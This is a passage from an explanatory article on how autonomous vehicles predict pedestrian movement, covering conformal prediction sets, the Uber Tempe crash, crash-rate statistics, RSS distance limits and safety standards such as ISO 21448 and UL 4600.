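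The guarantee covers every hidden movement below the speed limit, so it does not depend on how often people step out. But a new observation can suddenly enlarge the hidden regions, for example when a van blocks the view, and the filter must then recheck that the backup still works. In randomised tests, the filter had the highest success rate of the methods with strict safety constraints at every obstacle density. It also worked on a real robot.

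Treating every blind spot as occupied would make a car drive very slowly along any street lined with parked vehicles. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) reduces this caution by tracking where a hidden road user could still be, given what the car has seen so far. The planner also accounts for what the car may see next, so the car can continue if the view clears and nobody is there. The paper demonstrates this in one simulated scenario.

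### New situations and rare behaviour

A car's driving can make pedestrians behave differently from those in the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this effect is small if the car drives conservatively and in a socially acceptable way. This is plausible when the car passes at a distance, but less so at a crossing, where pedestrians watch the car to decide whether to cross.

Prediction sets can miss rare behaviour even if nobody reacts to the car. Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated such crossings. If they make up less than 5 per cent of the calibration cases, valid 95 per cent sets may miss all of them unless the engineer calibrates the sets separately for crossings of this kind.

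The coverage guarantee is also an average over all recorded trajectories, but a robot may act on only some of its forecasts. For example, the filter in *Predictive Semantic Safety* accepts a new forecast only after checking that the robot's backup manoeuvre remains possible. The guarantee does not apply to the accepted forecasts as a separate group. If the filter tends to reject forecasts of large danger, the ones it accepts may underestimate the danger more often than average.

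### When no clear path exists

Lindemann and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a plan always exists if people's positions change little from one step to the next, but Dixit and colleagues' planner sometimes found none. The best solution is to keep a backup manoeuvre available at all times, though this can still fail when someone appears unexpectedly or a forecast changes sharply.

Stopping is the usual last resort. A 2018 Arizona order required driverless test vehicles to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a system failure, and gave a complete stop as an example. But other vehicles can still hit a stationary car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Atlanta in October 2026. The robotaxi had stopped in its lane to yield to a pickup truck travelling the wrong way down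 a one-way street. As the truck turned, its trailer hit the robotaxi, and a passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. Stopping was probably still reasonable, but a place further from the truck's turning path would have been safer. Stopping on a railway crossing or just beyond a blind bend is more dangerous.

If every possible path enters a prediction set, the sets alone don't show which path is least bad. The planner also has to compare how likely each path is to cause a collision and how severe that collision would be. Hard braking is usually a good choice because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. In the Santa Monica collision, braking removed about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

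Uber's software in Tempe did the opposite. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometres an hour. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it.

### When the car does not follow the plan

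The same software also delayed emergency braking by one second, during which the car travelled almost 19 metres. Uber added the delay to check that the danger was real and give the operator time to take over, because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Oversized prediction sets could make a planner brake unnecessarily so often that it is hard to use. Engineers could respond by adding a similar delay, but the safety proof would then no longer apply to the car's behaviour.

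Ordinary control errors are easier to handle. An engineer can measure how far the vehicle strays from its planned positions and add a calibrated margin to the safety distance. If pedestrians leave their prediction sets in at most 4 per cent of runs and the vehicle exceeds its margin in at most 1 per cent, then by the union bound at most 5 per cent of runs have either failure. The calibration runs must use the same vehicle and controller as the deployed system. A margin measured on dry roads may be too small on ice.

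### Five per cent compared with road risk

Even if every premise holds, a limit of 5 per cent per run is far too high for a public road. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that 6,529 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes in 2025. The quarterly distances in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) add up to about 5,350 billion kilometres, so about one pedestrian died for every 820 million kilometres driven.

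Most collisions do not kill anyone, so counting injuries as well as deaths gives a fairer comparison. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) gives 7,080 deaths and an estimated 71,635 injuries for 2024, or one pedestrian killed or injured for every 67 million kilometres driven.

Suppose a car has one encounter with pedestrians per kilometre, each similar to the 30-second runs of Lindemann and colleagues. A failure probability of 0.05 then permits one failure every 20 kilometres, more than 3 million times the rate at which US traffic kills or injures pedestrians. The official figures understate the rate on city streets because they include motorways, where few people walk, and omit unreported minor collisions, but neither correction is nearly large enough to explain the difference.

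A much smaller δ requires much more data. For a failure probability of one in a million, the rank formula requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, or almost a year of continuous recording at 30 seconds each. With one encounter per kilometre, the limit on failures would still be 67 times the official rate of deaths and injuries. Matching that rate would take about 67 million cases, or 64 years of recording.

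A large fleet could collect this much data. With only the minimum number of cases, however, a single labelling error could enlarge the prediction sets until they blocked the street. The recordings would also have to remain representative as the software, the streets and people's habits changed. One unmodelled danger that occurred once in 100,000 encounters would invalidate the one-in-a-million figure.

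The usual reply is that most misses are harmless and that prediction sets are only one layer of protection. Suppose people leave their sets in 5 per cent of encounters, one in 100 of those people moves into the car's path, and emergency braking prevents nine in ten of the collisions that would follow. The collision rate is then one in 20,000 encounters, which is 1,000 times lower than the 5 per cent miss rate but still more than 3,000 times the official rate of deaths and injuries. Much of the remaining reduction would have to come from smaller prediction errors, slower driving near people and better emergency responses, none of which the coverage guarantee measures.

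Multiplying such probabilities also assumes that the layers fail independently. In Tempe, they did not provide independent protection. The self-driving software misclassified Herzberg, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and the operator was looking down. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a closed-course test that replicated the conditions, a standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run at the same time.

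The layers also make it hard to see what the prediction sets contribute. In the tests of *Predictive Semantic Safety*, 149 of 150 runs were safe with the conformal margin and 148 without it. A difference of one run is not evidence that calibration helped, but 150 runs are too few to rule out a benefit in rare cases.

### Worst-case limits on behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces probabilities with limits on what road users may reasonably do. The car must keep enough distance to respond safely to any behaviour within these limits. For a stationary person ahead, the required distance is

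d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b).

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration before it responds, and b the braking it can rely on. At 10 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 17.4 metres. For people who move, the car must also allow for how far they could travel while it responds and brakes.

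The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 sets out which assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour such models need to consider, including other road users' speeds, accelerations and response times. It does not prescribe numerical limits for them.

As long as pedestrians stay within the assumed limits, this approach covers rare behaviour as well as common behaviour. It does not need exchangeable data, and it still holds if people react to the car. But someone has to choose the limits. If a car allows for pedestrians moving at up to 2 metres a second, a running child can exceed the limit. If it allows for 4.5 metres a second in any direction, it may never get past anyone, as happened to the planner that always used reachable sets in tests by Contreras and colleagues. RSS also aims only to keep the car from causing a collision, which is a weaker goal than avoiding all collisions.

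Conformal sets and worst-case limits work well together. A planner can use conformal sets to guide ordinary movement, where worst-case regions would be too large, and worst-case limits to check whether the car can still stop. It then has to keep a safe response available in case a pedestrian does something unlikely, but it doesn't have to avoid everywhere she could reach over the next 4.8 seconds.

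### Safety cases and driving evidence

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. The Tempe crash is a clear example, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Developers who follow the standard identify situations that the design handles badly, reduce the risk in the known ones and search for unknown ones. A coverage test can help with this work, but it is a poor way to find unfamiliar situations because it averages over familiar ones.

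UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Each premise of the coverage argument can become a claim in the safety case. For example, detection tests support the first premise, and records of failed plans show how often the fourth is false. Fleet operators can also count how often tracked pedestrians leave their prediction sets at each location, then slow the fleet or recalibrate where coverage drops. This count omits pedestrians the sensors never detected, so missed detections need a separate check.

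Evidence from driving covers the whole system, including interactions that no component test covers, but measuring rare harms takes enormous distances. A fleet that has injured nobody must drive about 200 million kilometres to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of pedestrian deaths and injuries is below the US average of one per 67 million kilometres. For deaths alone, it must drive about 2.5 billion kilometres. The driving must also be comparable to the driving behind the US average, and kilometres driven before a major software change may count for less. Coverage can be measured much sooner, so it is useful as an early warning even though it does not measure harm.

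### What robotaxi operators have published

Uber and Waymo have both published research on forecasts with several possible paths. Cui and colleagues, who worked in the Uber group that ran the Tempe vehicle, published a network for this a few months after the crash, and Chai and colleagues developed *MultiPath* at Waymo. These papers do not show which forecasts the companies' cars used on the road or how the planners responded to them.

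Crash reports are also of limited help in judging how a robotaxi handles uncertainty. Waymo's accounts of the Santa Monica and Atlanta incidents describe how the vehicles moved and when the robotaxi braked or stopped. An outsider would also need to know what probability the software had assigned to a hidden child, and whether that estimate had lowered the car's speed.

No robotaxi operator appears to have published whether its planner uses conformal sets, what failure probability it accepts, how often pedestrians leave the predicted regions, or in what share of decisions the planner finds no clear path. The Tempe investigation is unusually informative because the NTSB obtained Uber's recorded classifications and predicted paths. The NTSB recommended requiring companies that test self-driving vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time.
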